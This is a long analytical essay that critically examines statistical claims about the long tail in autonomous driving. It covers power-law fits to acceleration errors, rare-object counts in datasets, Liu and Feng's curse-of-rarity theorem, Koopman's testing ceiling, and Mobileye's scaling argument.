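Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, looked for a power law in how vehicles accelerate. They used recordings of human drivers in Germany, the United States and China, and nine datasets that they class as autonomous. Seven of the nine come from cars with adaptive cruise control or similar driver assistance, so "autonomous" in the title mostly does not refer to an ADS.

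A neural network took the preceding 2.4 seconds of driving and predicted the vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. It also predicted a standard deviation, which estimates how far off the forecast is likely to be. Chen and colleagues divided each actual error by that standard deviation. The result, *r*, is the variable in their study. An *r* of 5 means that the vehicle sped up or braked five predicted standard deviations away from the forecast. They then fitted the curve

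P(|*r*| > *x*) = (1 + *x*/*a*)^(1/*k*), with *a* > 0 and *k* < 0.

The added 1, called the "shift", makes the probability equal 1 at *x* = 0, where an ordinary power law diverges. As *x* grows, the curve approaches a power law with α = 1/|*k*|.

R² averaged about 0.97 across the 27 fits, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the lowest was 0.741. Chen and colleagues also compared how often errors larger than five standard deviations occurred with how often each model predicted them. The Gaussian, or bell curve, underestimated their frequency by a factor of about 71,000 on average. The shifted power law came close, with observed frequencies averaging 88% of its predictions.

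This is good evidence that surprising accelerations are far more common than that particular bell curve allows, but much weaker evidence for a power law. A curve with two adjustable parameters can closely follow many tails that fall smoothly from 1 towards 0. At one signalized intersection, the fit for acceleration along the road had an R² of 0.997 with *k* = −0.015, which makes α about 67. With those parameters, the formula puts 1.9% of errors beyond five standard deviations, while an exponential of matching scale puts 1.7% there. One of the best fits in the study is therefore practically indistinguishable from the exponential, the standard light-tailed distribution, over the range that matters. At the other extreme, the fit to Argoverse 2, a dataset from several US cities, gives an α of about 1.2, so the "uniform" law includes both nearly exponential tails and much heavier ones.

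The comparison with other distributions was also uneven, because Chen and colleagues fitted the shifted power law to each dataset but fixed the standard deviation of the others at 1. That would be fair if the network's predicted standard deviations were right, but in at least one dataset they almost certainly weren't. For a set of Toyota Corollas using adaptive cruise control in Florida, the fitted curve puts about 21% of errors beyond five predicted standard deviations. A distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 can put at most 4% there, because 4% of values at a squared distance of 25 already account for all of the variance. The network's predicted standard deviations were apparently far too small, so some of the apparent heaviness of the tail comes from its forecasts and not from the driving. A wider bell curve would have fitted better, though perhaps not well enough.

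Two other measures in the study don't settle the question. The formula for the first, which Chen and colleagues call log-likelihood, doesn't use the data, so the bell curve scores −466.459 on every dataset. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares each model with the observations, and a lower score means a closer match. On average, the shifted power law scores lower than the bell curve. But for acceleration along the road on German highways, the Laplace distribution scored 0.203, lower than the shifted power law's 0.292. Chen and colleagues group the Laplace with the heavy-tailed distributions, although it is light-tailed by Wierman's definition because its tails are exponential.

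Establishing a power law would require fitting other distributions as carefully as the power law and comparing them all on extreme observations, preferably ones not used in the fitting. Wierman warns that the simple, appealing methods for estimating heavy tails "have BIG problems". Even if a power law passed this test, it would apply only over a limited range, because tire grip caps how hard a car can brake. Extreme value theory offers methods for analyzing only the most extreme observations.

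Chen and colleagues also ran traffic simulations in which each vehicle drew its accelerations from one of the two distributions. With the bell curve, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. At the real-world rate the team used, about two crashes per million miles, they would have crashed about 70 times. With the shifted power law, they crashed 3.1 times per million miles, which was not significantly different from the real-world rate.

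That agreement is based on very few crashes. The published test statistic of 0.88 implies about four crashes in 1.3 million simulated miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The benchmark also came from US national statistics, while the simulated traffic was modelled on German highways. The simulations show that the assumed tail can determine whether any crashes occur, but not that this tail has the right shape. The bell curve may have failed partly because it was narrow.

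### Kinds of situation have no natural order

In the engineer's bar chart, each bar is a kind of situation, and none of this applies to the chart's tail. "Mattress in lane" is neither larger nor smaller than "wheelchair chasing a duck", so it makes no sense to ask for the probability that a situation exceeds either one. The bars have no order until someone sorts them by height, which creates the tail.

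Sorting any set of counts from highest to lowest produces a declining curve. If a fleet recorded 2,000 episodes from 1,000 equally common kinds of situation, then by chance the most frequent kind would appear about eight times, about 270 kinds would appear exactly once, and about 135 would not appear. The sorted chart would have a short head and a long, low tail, even though no kind is rarer than any other.

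The sorted curve can itself follow a power law. In the general form of Zipf's law, the frequency of the kind at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^β, so with β = 1 the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the first. One can apply the textbook definitions to the chart by picking a kind at random and treating its frequency as the variable *X*. But the large values of *X* then belong to the *common* kinds, so a heavy tail would contain "following a car in the same lane", and the mattress would be among the small values near zero.

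Alternatively, one can pick an episode at random and treat the frequency rank of its kind as the variable. This puts the mattress back in the tail, but a rank of, say, 4,000 means only that 3,999 kinds were more common in that dataset. The rank would change with a different year of recordings or a different way of dividing situations into kinds.

### How steep are the measured counts?

The available object counts are very uneven. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) combined 423,798 images from eleven existing driving datasets, and annotators searched all of them for 90 classes of rare object or scene. In the 344,966 images whose labels are public, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 images.

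*The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post by Mostipak for the data-software company Voxel51, reports that annotators in one dataset drew about 125,000 boxes around traffic cones, 32 around firefighters, 14 around donkeys and 6 around medical personnel. Another widely used dataset, nuScenes, has 493,322 boxes around cars and 49 around ambulances.

Mostipak writes that the sorted chart of any large driving dataset has "almost always the same" shape, a few tall bars and then a long slope. That may be true, but it describes only the chart's appearance, which many formulas can produce. Embacher and colleagues likewise compare their sorted curve with those of two other datasets instead of fitting a formula to it.

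A rough check of the published totals suggests that SearchAD's class counts don't follow a simple power law. A power law that falls from 125,000 boxes for the most common class to 6 for the 90th most common needs a β of about 2.2. That implies about 185,000 boxes in total, but SearchAD has 513,265. Lowering β to match the total would give the rarest class more than 800 boxes instead of 6. The real counts stay high for longer than a power law through both endpoints would, then drop more sharply.

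We can infer little about the road from this check, though, because Embacher and colleagues selected the classes for their effect on driving, their danger and their regulatory importance. The list leaves out cars and ordinary pedestrians, which form the head of any driving dataset, and it cannot include objects that nobody thought of. The way objects are divided into classes also changes the curve, since splitting one large class into four smaller ones lengthens the tail even when the objects stay the same. SearchAD has separate classes for statues of cows, deer, elephants, horses and lions, but puts much of the living wildlife into one. Embacher and colleagues criticize another dataset, OpenAD, whose automatically generated classes include "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone".

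How a team gathers its images affects class frequencies just as much. Classes in CODA, a dataset of corner cases, appear about ten times as often as many classes in SearchAD, partly because CODA's team selected scenes that contained them. Embacher and colleagues avoided this selection in SearchAD by labeling whole datasets, which they argue preserves the natural distribution. However, it preserves only the distribution in those datasets, some of which were collected for particular purposes. One covers adverse conditions such as fog and snow, and another covers small hazards on the road. The largest, a collection of traffic-sign images, supplied only about a quarter of all the images in SearchAD but 76% of the training images of caravan trailers.

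The number of boxes can also overstate the number of encounters. The 14 donkey boxes come from 9 images, and some of the sources contain successive video frames, so the same animal can be counted more than once. About one image in 38,000 contains a donkey, but converting that to donkeys per mile would require knowing how far the vehicles drove.

Most importantly, nearly all of these classes are objects, so counting them misses rare combinations of common things. Mostipak's example of a cyclist carrying a ladder would count as one more bicycle.

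The KITScenes LongTail dataset comes closer to counting situations. According to Voxel51's *Visualize Rare Driving Scenarios with FiftyOne*, the dataset's creators decided which types of event were long-tail by taking nuScenes as a reference distribution and applying the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a small share of causes accounts for most of the effects. This method sets where the tail begins but does not test whether the events follow a Pareto distribution.

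Theory gives some reason to expect a log-normal distribution instead of a power law. Suppose a kind of situation combines many independent conditions, such as the weather, the type of road, an object and somebody's behavior. Its frequency is then the product of their probabilities, and Wierman shows that products of many independent factors tend towards a log-normal distribution. Real conditions are not independent, since snow changes both the road and how people drive, so this argument doesn't establish the log-normal either. But the log-normal is a plausible alternative, and it can look much like a power law over part of its range.

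Telling the two apart would require sorting driving situations into a fixed set of categories and counting how often each occurs over a known amount of ordinary driving. Without such a count, a power law for driving situations is an assumption, both in Koopman's "heavy tail distribution of surprises" and in the Zipf model in Mobileye's post.

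## Is rarity the problem, whatever the shape of the distribution?

In their 2024 comment, Liu and Feng write that the shape of the distribution of safety-critical events, "whether it exhibits a long tail or not, is not essential". They think the difficulty is that dangerous situations are rare and arise in environments with many variables, such as the weather, the road layout and the behavior of everyone nearby. They call this combination the curse of rarity and support their argument with a theorem about how neural networks learn.

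If Liu and Feng are right, researchers don't need to find out whether driving situations follow a power law or a log-normal distribution. The theorem shows that rarity can make learning very slow, but the size of the effect depends on how noisy ordinary driving data are. Liu and Feng assume that noise level instead of measuring it, and their proof doesn't depend on the number of variables.

### What the theorem states

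Training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ, to maximize an average score E[*f*_θ(*X*)]. Here *X* is a randomly drawn sample, such as a labeled image or a moment of simulated driving, and *f*_θ(*X*) measures how well the network handles it. The training program needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average score fastest. It can't average over all possible driving, so it draws *n* samples, computes the gradient *Y* for each one, and takes the mean. Call this the all-data estimate:

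(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ) / *n*.

Liu and Feng then split all possible samples into a set *B* of critical but rare events and a set *A* of normal events, which contains everything else. The critical-only estimate replaces the gradient of every normal sample with zero, adds up the gradients of the critical samples and still divides by *n*. A gradient has one component for each parameter, but the theorem treats each component separately, so *Y* can stand for a single number.

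The theorem needs two assumptions, which we can call zero average and equal noise:

- zero average: E[*Y* × 1_A] = 0, where 1_A is 1 for a normal sample and 0 otherwise. Normal data contribute nothing to the gradient on average.
- equal noise: E[*Y*² × 1_B] = E[*Y*²] × P(*B*), where 1_B does the same for critical samples. The squared gradient is on average as large for critical samples as for normal ones.

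Zero average makes both estimates correct on average. It also means that the critical-only estimate can't have the larger variance, because leaving out the normal samples removes their squared gradients without moving the mean. Adding equal noise gives the main result:

Var(all-data) ≥ 10^*r* × Var(critical-only), where *r* = −log₁₀ P(*B*).

Liu and Feng call *r* the rarity of the critical events. In the proof, μ is the true gradient, and *n* times the critical-only variance equals P(*B*) × E[*Y*²] − μ². Since P(*B*) is at most 1, this is no more than P(*B*) × (E[*Y*²] − μ²), which is P(*B*) times *n* times the all-data variance.

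### One critical sample in a million

Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint gives 10⁻⁶ as an example of P(*B*). The rarity is then 6, and the all-data estimate has at least a million times the variance of the critical-only estimate, or a thousand times the standard deviation.

If the typical (root-mean-square) gradient in training is 1 for normal and critical samples alike, and the critical gradients average 0.5, the true gradient is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. The all-data estimate takes about four trillion samples, including about four million critical ones, to bring its standard error down to the size of that gradient, and even then it is crude. The critical-only estimate reaches the same standard error with about four million samples, of which about four are critical.

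Critical events turn up once in a million samples whichever estimate the program uses, so finding four of them means recording four million samples. The all-data estimate needs a further factor of a million because of noise from the normal samples, and the theorem describes only this second factor. If critical events became ten times rarer, the critical-only estimate would need ten times as many samples and the all-data estimate a hundred times as many.

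Liu and Feng point out that as a vehicle becomes safer, its developers have fewer safety-critical events to learn from. Each tenfold reduction in the rate of these events raises their rarity by one on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

### What grows, and how fast?

Liu and Feng write that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but this is true of their bound only because they define rarity as a logarithm. Since 10^*r* equals 1/P(*B*), making the critical events half as likely doubles the factor. Most readers would say that the factor grows linearly with the number of samples per critical event. In the preprint, they wrote the bound with 1/P(*B*) and said that the data needed would often grow "dramatically", which is less likely to mislead.

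The variance of the all-data estimate doesn't have to grow as events become rarer. In the example above, it is practically 1/*n* whether P(*B*) is one in a thousand or one in a million, while the critical-only variance falls from 10⁻³/*n* to 10⁻⁶/*n*. Liu and Feng say that the critical-only variance "will not be affected significantly by the rarity", but under equal noise it must fall in proportion to P(*B*) unless the gradients become larger as events become rarer. They give no reason to expect larger gradients.

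The noise does get worse relative to the signal. In the same example, the true gradient falls from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ while the noise stays the same. The 2022 preprint states that the ratio of the squared gradient to the variance becomes very small and "makes the problem even worse". The 2024 text omits this ratio, although the ratio explains the difficulty better than the variance does.

### Are ordinary driving data that noisy?

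Under the two assumptions, the gradients of normal samples average to zero, but each is typically as large as the gradient of a critical sample. If every normal sample instead gave a gradient of exactly zero, the zero-average assumption would still hold but the equal-noise assumption would fail. Both estimates would then add up the same numbers, and the penalty would vanish.

There are many cases in between. The table keeps P(*B*) at one in a million and varies the typical gradient of the normal samples.

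| Typical gradient of a normal sample, relative to a critical one | All-data variance, relative to critical-only variance |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000,000 |
| One-tenth | 10,000 |
| One-hundredth | 100 |
| One-thousandth | 2 |
| Zero | 1 |

The same rarity could therefore bring a millionfold penalty or none. Only measuring the gradients during training would show which applies, and neither the preprint nor the comment does that.

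Liu and Feng defend equal noise by pointing to the beginning of training. Engineers usually start a network with random parameters, so its gradients should be about equally erratic for normal and critical samples. That seems reasonable, but for a network learning from labeled examples, the zero-average assumption is least plausible at this stage. A network that can't yet recognize a car has a lot to learn from ordinary traffic, so ordinary samples will push its parameters in a consistent direction. Once it handles ordinary traffic well, the gradients from those samples may average close to zero, but the individual gradients will often be small as well, so equal noise is least plausible then.

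Liu and Feng add that neither assumption has to hold exactly. For zero average, it is enough if the normal contribution is close to zero and dramatically smaller than the critical one. This relaxes the assumption less than it seems to, because the critical contribution is multiplied by P(*B*), which makes it only 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the example. If the normal samples had an average gradient of only 0.001, they would contribute 2,000 times as much as the critical samples. The critical-only estimate would then leave out nearly all of the objective's gradient.

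The theorem fits some kinds of reinforcement learning better, where a program tries out actions and learns from rewards or penalties. In the preprint, the program's objective is the accident rate, and in normal traffic almost no action leads to a crash. One standard method, called actor-critic, subtracts a second network's estimate of how risky the current state is. While that network is untrained, the subtraction can give harmless actions large gradients, which cancel out over the actions the program might have chosen. Both assumptions can then hold. Another method, REINFORCE, uses only what actually happened. If only crashes count, a drive without a crash scores zero, its gradient is exactly zero, and the theorem's penalty disappears. Liu and Feng mention both methods but don't make this distinction.

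Gradients can be exactly zero in practice. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a model from Google's Gemma family to answer questions about driving scenes. The model generated eight answers to each question, and each answer was rewarded according to how it compared with the other seven, so eight identical answers produced no gradient. By the end of 500 training steps, no logged group of eight produced a gradient. Easy scenes produced none because all the answers were right, and difficult edge cases could produce none because all the answers were wrong. Learning stopped there because the training signal was missing, even without noise from normal data. The paper suggests continuous rewards or a higher weight on safety-critical questions. A higher weight alone would not help where all eight answers agree, because they would all receive the same larger reward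 or penalty.

Whether normal data contribute zero also depends on what the designers reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives the vehicle a reward signal at every normal moment and a separate penalty for a catastrophe. The designers want normal driving to shape the policy, so there is no reason for its contribution to average zero. Most vehicles that people would ride in need such an objective, because a car that only has to avoid crashes can do so by staying parked.

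### Where do the many variables come in?

The shape of the distribution doesn't affect the theorem, which reduces the whole distribution to a single number, P(*B*). A road with one hazard that appears in a millionth of samples has the same P(*B*) as a road with a million different hazards that each appear in a trillionth. The theorem does include a number of dimensions, *d*, but *d* counts the network's parameters, not the variables that describe a driving scene. The rest of the distribution may still matter for safety, as Koopman and Mobileye both argue.

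The preprint treats the number of variables as a separate problem, the "curse of dimensionality", a term coined by the mathematician Richard Bellman. Approximating a smoothly varying function to within 0.1 by evaluating it on a grid requires on the order of 10 points along each variable. The number of evaluations therefore grows exponentially, in the ordinary sense, with the number of variables. Three variables require about 1,000 evaluations, and ten require about ten billion.

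Liu and Feng argue that the two curses compound each other because the known remedies for each fail under the other. Deep learning copes with many variables but struggles when the events of interest are rare. Reliability engineers have long simulated rare failures with methods such as making them happen more often and correcting the result afterward, but the variance of those methods can grow enormously as variables are added. Driving involves both many variables and rare events, so neither set of methods is enough.

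This seems a better argument for their position than the theorem, and later papers describe the same obstacle. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) says that automated searches for failures often scale poorly when they must vary the paths of many road users at once. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) observes that the movements of several vehicles over time form a high-dimensional distribution, and that a shortage of risky examples makes it harder to fit. Both papers make these points to motivate their own methods, so the points are informed opinion more than independent tests.

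### Perception, prediction, decisions and testing

Liu and Feng write that common cases in safety-critical perception tasks often outnumber rare ones by more than 10⁶ to 1. They say existing remedies, such as giving rare classes more weight or creating extra examples of them, usually handle imbalances of less than 10³ to 1. They conclude that driving has a different problem from the imbalance vision researchers are used to.

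The 10³ figure is cited to a 2019 survey of class imbalance in deep learning, and the 10⁶ figure to Kalra and Paddock's 2016 paper on how many miles a test fleet must drive to demonstrate reliability. The survey concerns examples per class, which is a different ratio from events per mile. Counted by bounding boxes, traffic cones outnumber medical personnel by about 21,000 to 1 in SearchAD, and cars outnumber ambulances by about 10,000 to 1 in nuScenes. Neither ratio reaches a million to one, but both exceed what the remedies usually handle, so the practical warning still holds.

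Liu and Feng also point out that misreading an object in many successive video frames can be dangerous, but is much less likely than misreading it in a single frame, which may do no harm. How much less likely depends on whether the errors are independent. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of being misread, the probability of misreading ten in a row would be 10⁻²⁰. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that misreads one is quite likely to misread the next.

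In prediction, small errors can have large effects. If a car slightly misjudges where a jaywalker is heading, it may brake for no reason or fail to brake at all. Similar errors in how a simulator models pedestrians and drivers can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is. In decision making, a scarcity of dangerous examples makes the gradients noisy, as the theorem describes. Some engineers instead try to prove that a vehicle is safe, using assumptions such as a limit on sensor error. Liu and Feng say rarity affects this approach too, because it is hard to check that an assumption holds in every rare event.

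"Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles" estimates that testing would require hundreds of millions of miles of normal driving, and says that existing shortcuts mostly handle short scenarios with few moving road users. Testing means estimating a small probability, which requires no gradient unless the testers are training a network. Proofs of safety involve no gradient either. In this part of the comment, "curse of rarity" therefore has a broader meaning than in the theorem and covers too few examples, noisy training, slow measurement and untestable assumptions. All of these result from rarity, but the formal definition applies only to noisy training.

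### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The preprint calls the curse of rarity and the curse of dimensionality together the "root cause" of the long-tail challenge, and describes them as "completely different." The comment redefines the curse of rarity to include the curse of dimensionality, so that it means rare events in a space of many variables. The theorem is essentially unchanged, so the new definition covers more than the theorem does.

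The comment also drops the preprint's claim about a "dilemma zone", in which autonomous vehicles were not safe enough to deploy in large numbers, but only large numbers of them could collect the data that would make them safer. The preprint estimated that collecting this data would take on the order of a trillion miles of driving. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, with some six million reported crashes, so the preprint proposed learning from cars with human drivers. The obstacle is that people and software drive differently.

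Both versions state that no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available. On the scale of the engineering society SAE, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself within its ODD without needing a human to take over. The comment appeared on 5 June 2024 and is now out of date if "commercially available" includes taxi rides. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via a Single Inference from a Single Model*, a January 2025 paper, describes the autonomous vehicles then in service as Level 4, restricted to specific local areas. Waymo's robotaxis were on the streets of San Francisco in December 2025.

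The "significant gap" in safety that Liu and Feng described in 2024 also needs an update. The preprint put the gap at more than tenfold, comparing about 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers with about 20 disengagements per million miles for the best autonomous vehicle. The comparison was weak because a disengagement means only that automated driving was switched off during a test, which need not involve any danger. The comment omits it. By July 2026, Liu's own university was announcing that self-driving cars are safer than people in most routine driving (University of Michigan Engineering, *Self-driving cars*, 2026). However, Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, holds that the comparison with human drivers is still unsettled.

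### Who decides what belongs in *B*?

Liu and Feng admit that defining and identifying *A* and *B* is "non-trivial" and depends on the task. This seriously limits the theorem's use in the long-tail debate. They had complained that nobody had defined the long-tail challenge, but their theorem assumes that a set of critical events has already been defined. The theorem addresses how hard learning is once *B* is given, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether a stopped school bus or a mattress belongs in *B*.

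The theorem does limit the choice of *B*, because everything left in *A* must contribute roughly nothing to the gradient. But the gradient depends on the objective and on the current state of the network, so the right *B* differs from one task to another and may change during training. *B* also need not match what people call dangerous. The preprint notes that even a recording of a crash contains stretches that belong in *A*, because nothing critical has happened yet. It also acknowledges that which events are in *A* or *B* is usually unknown during training, and that how to construct the critical-only estimate is an open question.

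Liu and Feng observe that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they hope that future systems will likewise handle rare events by reasoning from normal ones. This remedy can work only if normal driving contains information about rare events. The zero average means that normal driving contributes no such information for the objective being trained. The remedy therefore needs a learning method to which the theorem doesn't apply, and human drivers are some evidence that such methods exist.

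The preprint recommends including near misses as well as crashes in *B*, because a vehicle needs examples of both getting out of trouble and failing to. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, likewise argues for learning from what did not happen. Liu's group has since put the advice into practice. Liu told University of Michigan Engineering that near misses occur about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing. Adding them to *B* therefore lowers *r* by about 3 without any change in the traffic.

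The group reports that training on both kinds of event improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track. The announcement doesn't give the crash rates behind that percentage, and the group was testing its own idea. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately reports that a driving policy learned more from simulated scenes altered to threaten that particular policy than from scenes altered at random. Both results suggest that concentrating on critical events helps, but neither tests whether noise from normal data was the reason.

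Liu also describes a "seesaw problem" in training. Engineers find a weakness and train the vehicle on variations of it, but later another side of the same weakness appears, or an entirely new one. A less noisy gradient would not obviously prevent this, because the vehicle has learned from the critical events it was given and fails on others.

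## When does the number of different rare situations matter?

The number of kinds of rare situation matters when engineers must find and repair a vehicle's weaknesses one at a time. If the vehicle had only a few weaknesses, engineers would soon repair them all, and Liu's seesaw would stop after a few rounds. With a hundred thousand, it could continue for as long as anyone kept testing. The number matters less when a single repair covers many kinds of situation. Liu and Feng's theorem doesn't include it.

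### Two fleets with the same surprise rate

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average. One fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both fleets drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix the surprises they find.

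If the engineers waited until the end to fix anything, each fleet would record about 1,000 surprises. The 100-kind fleet would meet every kind about ten times, so with luck its engineers could fix them all. The 100,000-kind fleet would meet about 995 different kinds, or 1% of the total, with about five repeats. Fixing those would remove 1% of the surprises, so the rate would improve from one per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

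The same calculation works for any number, *K*, of equally common kinds. A billion miles brings an average of 1,000/*K* encounters with each kind, and the chance of never encountering a given kind is exp(−1,000/*K*). The table assumes that every repair works.

| Kinds that share the same total rate | Kinds found in a billion miles | Miles per surprise after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.995% | 22 billion |
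| 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |

To make surprises ten times rarer, the fleet with 100 kinds of rare situations needs about 230 million test miles, and the fleet with 100,000 kinds needs about 230 billion, roughly the total distance driven in the United States in a month. In the ten billion miles that Musk named, the second fleet would encounter fewer than a tenth of its 100,000 kinds.

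A real fleet would probably face a mixture. Suppose half of the surprises come from 100 kinds of situation and the other half from 100,000. A billion miles of testing would remove nearly all of the first half, cutting the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per two million. Halving the rate again would take about 140 billion more miles. Koopman calls this limit the "heavy tail testing ceiling". Engineers who extrapolated from their early progress would expect the second halving far too soon.

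### How many kinds does one repair cover?

In this calculation, a kind is the set of situations that one repair fixes. If teaching the car to avoid mattresses also teaches it to avoid sofas and ladders, the three count as one kind, even if an engineer's bar chart lists them separately. Suppose each repair in the fleet with 100,000 kinds also fixed 99 related kinds. The fleet would then behave like the one with 1,000 kinds, and a billion miles would cut its surprises by almost two-thirds. If each repair also fixed 999 related kinds, the fleet would behave like the one with 100.

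Koopman's example assumes that repairs don't carry over in this way. He is less strict in his blog post from earlier that year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*. There he recommends generalizing from recorded data to whole classes of unusual situations, and says that a vehicle also needs a way to detect surprises.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect many different kinds of rare situations. It describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem, and puts the number of places where problems can occur at 100⁶, or one trillion. That figure counts each set of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets, still far more than engineers could repair individually.

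A commenter objected that having many possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". The commenter wrote that actual failures look more like software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The post's author replied that engineers who still have such simple faults have hardly begun on the long tail. Both could be right about different stages of development. But the objection shows that counting combinations doesn't give *K*, because most combinations may never cause a failure. The relevant number is how many kinds of situation account for the failures that actually happen.

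Another commenter argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and that in some fields testing may be enough to reach it. The author agreed. In the mixed fleet above, repairing faults one by one can reduce surprises to one per two million miles, but has no realistic chance of reducing them to one per hundred million.

### Mobileye's signal and noise

Koopman's engineers learn everything they need from one encounter. A neural network usually needs more encounters, partly because the other training examples interfere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) try to calculate how many more in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, published on Mobileye's company blog.

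Suppose a rare class of situation makes up a fraction *p* of the training examples. After *T* training steps with one example each, the network has seen the class about *pT* times. Each time, the example pushes one of the network's parameters in the correct direction, so the pushes add up:

signal ≈ *pT*.

Meanwhile, common examples push the same parameter at random. This happens because ordinary driving often allows several correct actions, such as changing lanes or staying put, but each recording shows only the one that the driver chose. Even a network that has learned the right odds gets pushed one way by one recording and the other way by the next. If the inputs have *d* dimensions, a random push has a size of about 1/√*d* along any particular direction. Random pushes partly cancel, so after *T* steps their total is about √*T* times the size of one push:

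noise ≈ √(*T*/*d*).

The network can learn the class once the signal is at least as large as the noise, which requires

*T* ≳ 1/(*dp*²).

With *p* = 10⁻⁶ and *d* = 10,000, the formula gives 100 million examples, of which 100 belong to the rare class. A class ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples, or ten billion. The all-data estimate in Liu and Feng's theorem also grows with the square of 1/*p*. But noise matters only if *d* is smaller than 1/*p*. With a million dimensions, the formula gives a million examples, in which the class appears about once, and nobody could learn it with fewer.

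### From one rare class to the whole tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the class at rank *i* has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), with β above 1. The classes beyond rank *i* together have a probability ε proportional to *i*^(1−β). If the network has learned every class up to rank *i*, then ε is its remaining error. Rewriting the probability of the class at rank *i* in terms of ε gives

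*p* ∝ ε^(β/(β−1)),

and putting this into the condition on *T* gives

*T* ∝ 1/ε^(2β/(β−1)), or ε ∝ *T*^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

At β = 2 the error falls as *T*^(−0.25), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. At β = 1.25 it falls as *T*^(−0.1), and halving it takes 1,024 times as much.

Noise accounts for only part of this. If the network could learn each class from a fixed number of appearances, regardless of the other examples, *T* would grow as 1/*p* and the exponent would double, so the error would fall as *T*^(−0.5) at β = 2 and *T*^(−0.2) at β = 1.25. With the heavier tail (β = 1.25), halving the error would still take 32 times as much data.

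The rest of the slowness comes from the number of classes. At β = 2, the 60 or so most common classes cover 99% of the total probability, while at β = 1.25 it takes about 57 million. Lowering β therefore has much the same effect as moving from Koopman's 100-kind fleet to his 100,000-kind fleet.

### How far does the derivation apply to driving?

The result is for a toy network with a single hidden layer. In its data, 90% of examples are of one common type, whose label is set by a coin flip. The other 10% are rare examples, each with a fixed label. Those labels may be chosen at random, so learning one doesn't help the network predict another. Real situations are more alike, and a network that has learned to avoid a mattress has probably learned something that helps it avoid a sofa.

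The toy also has a finite number of rare examples, whereas the formula for ε assumes an infinite tail. Once the network had learned most of these examples, its error would fall faster than the formula predicts.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the result a rigorous proof in their companion post, but the appendix shows only that a correct set of parameters exists and then estimates signal and noise by order of magnitude. The noise estimate also has a gap. In the correct solution, each hidden unit that handles rare examples is off for common ones and passes on no gradient while off, so common examples can't change its parameters. The noise must therefore come from an earlier stage of training, before the units have specialized, and the appendix doesn't show how long that stage lasts.

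No one measured β for driving, either. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that β = 1.25 gives an exponent of 0.1, which they call the "empirical ballpark", but that ballpark comes from language models, so the exponent is not a forecast for any real vehicle. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The post ends by presenting Meteor, the company's in-house tool for finding and fixing rare failures, as its way around the problem. The argument's central point, that noise from common examples can drown out a rare one, is still plausible.

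### Are the "Chinchilla" exponents below 0.1?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their slow rate with "the Chinchilla law", which they say has an exponent below 0.1. Chinchilla is a language model from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. That team trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

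loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, or pieces of text. Both exponents are well above 0.1. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published two years earlier, gives the smaller exponents: 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computing power. The exponents that the Mobileye posts attribute to Chinchilla therefore match Kaplan's.

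In Mobileye's arithmetic, a hundredfold reduction in error takes 10²⁰ times as much data if the exponent is 0.1, and about 14 million times as much if it is 0.28. The second figure is about seven trillion times smaller, but still out of reach for most purposes.

The two sets of exponents don't really contradict each other, because they measure different things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two teams used different parameterizations. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor of 1.69 on the loss, since text is never fully predictable, and their exponents describe only the loss above it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss with no floor. By Hoffmann's formula, a very large model trained on ten billion tokens has a loss of about 2.34, of which 0.65 is above the floor. Doubling the data cuts the part above the floor by 18% but the total by only 5%, close to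 the 6% that Kaplan's exponent predicts.

The error in Mobileye's derivation falls towards zero, so it is more like the loss above the floor, which has an exponent of 0.28. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe β = 2 as "a moderate tail like natural language" and predict an exponent of 0.25 for it. The real Chinchilla figure of 0.28 is closer to their prediction than the one they cited, though a match between a toy network and a language model isn't strong evidence.

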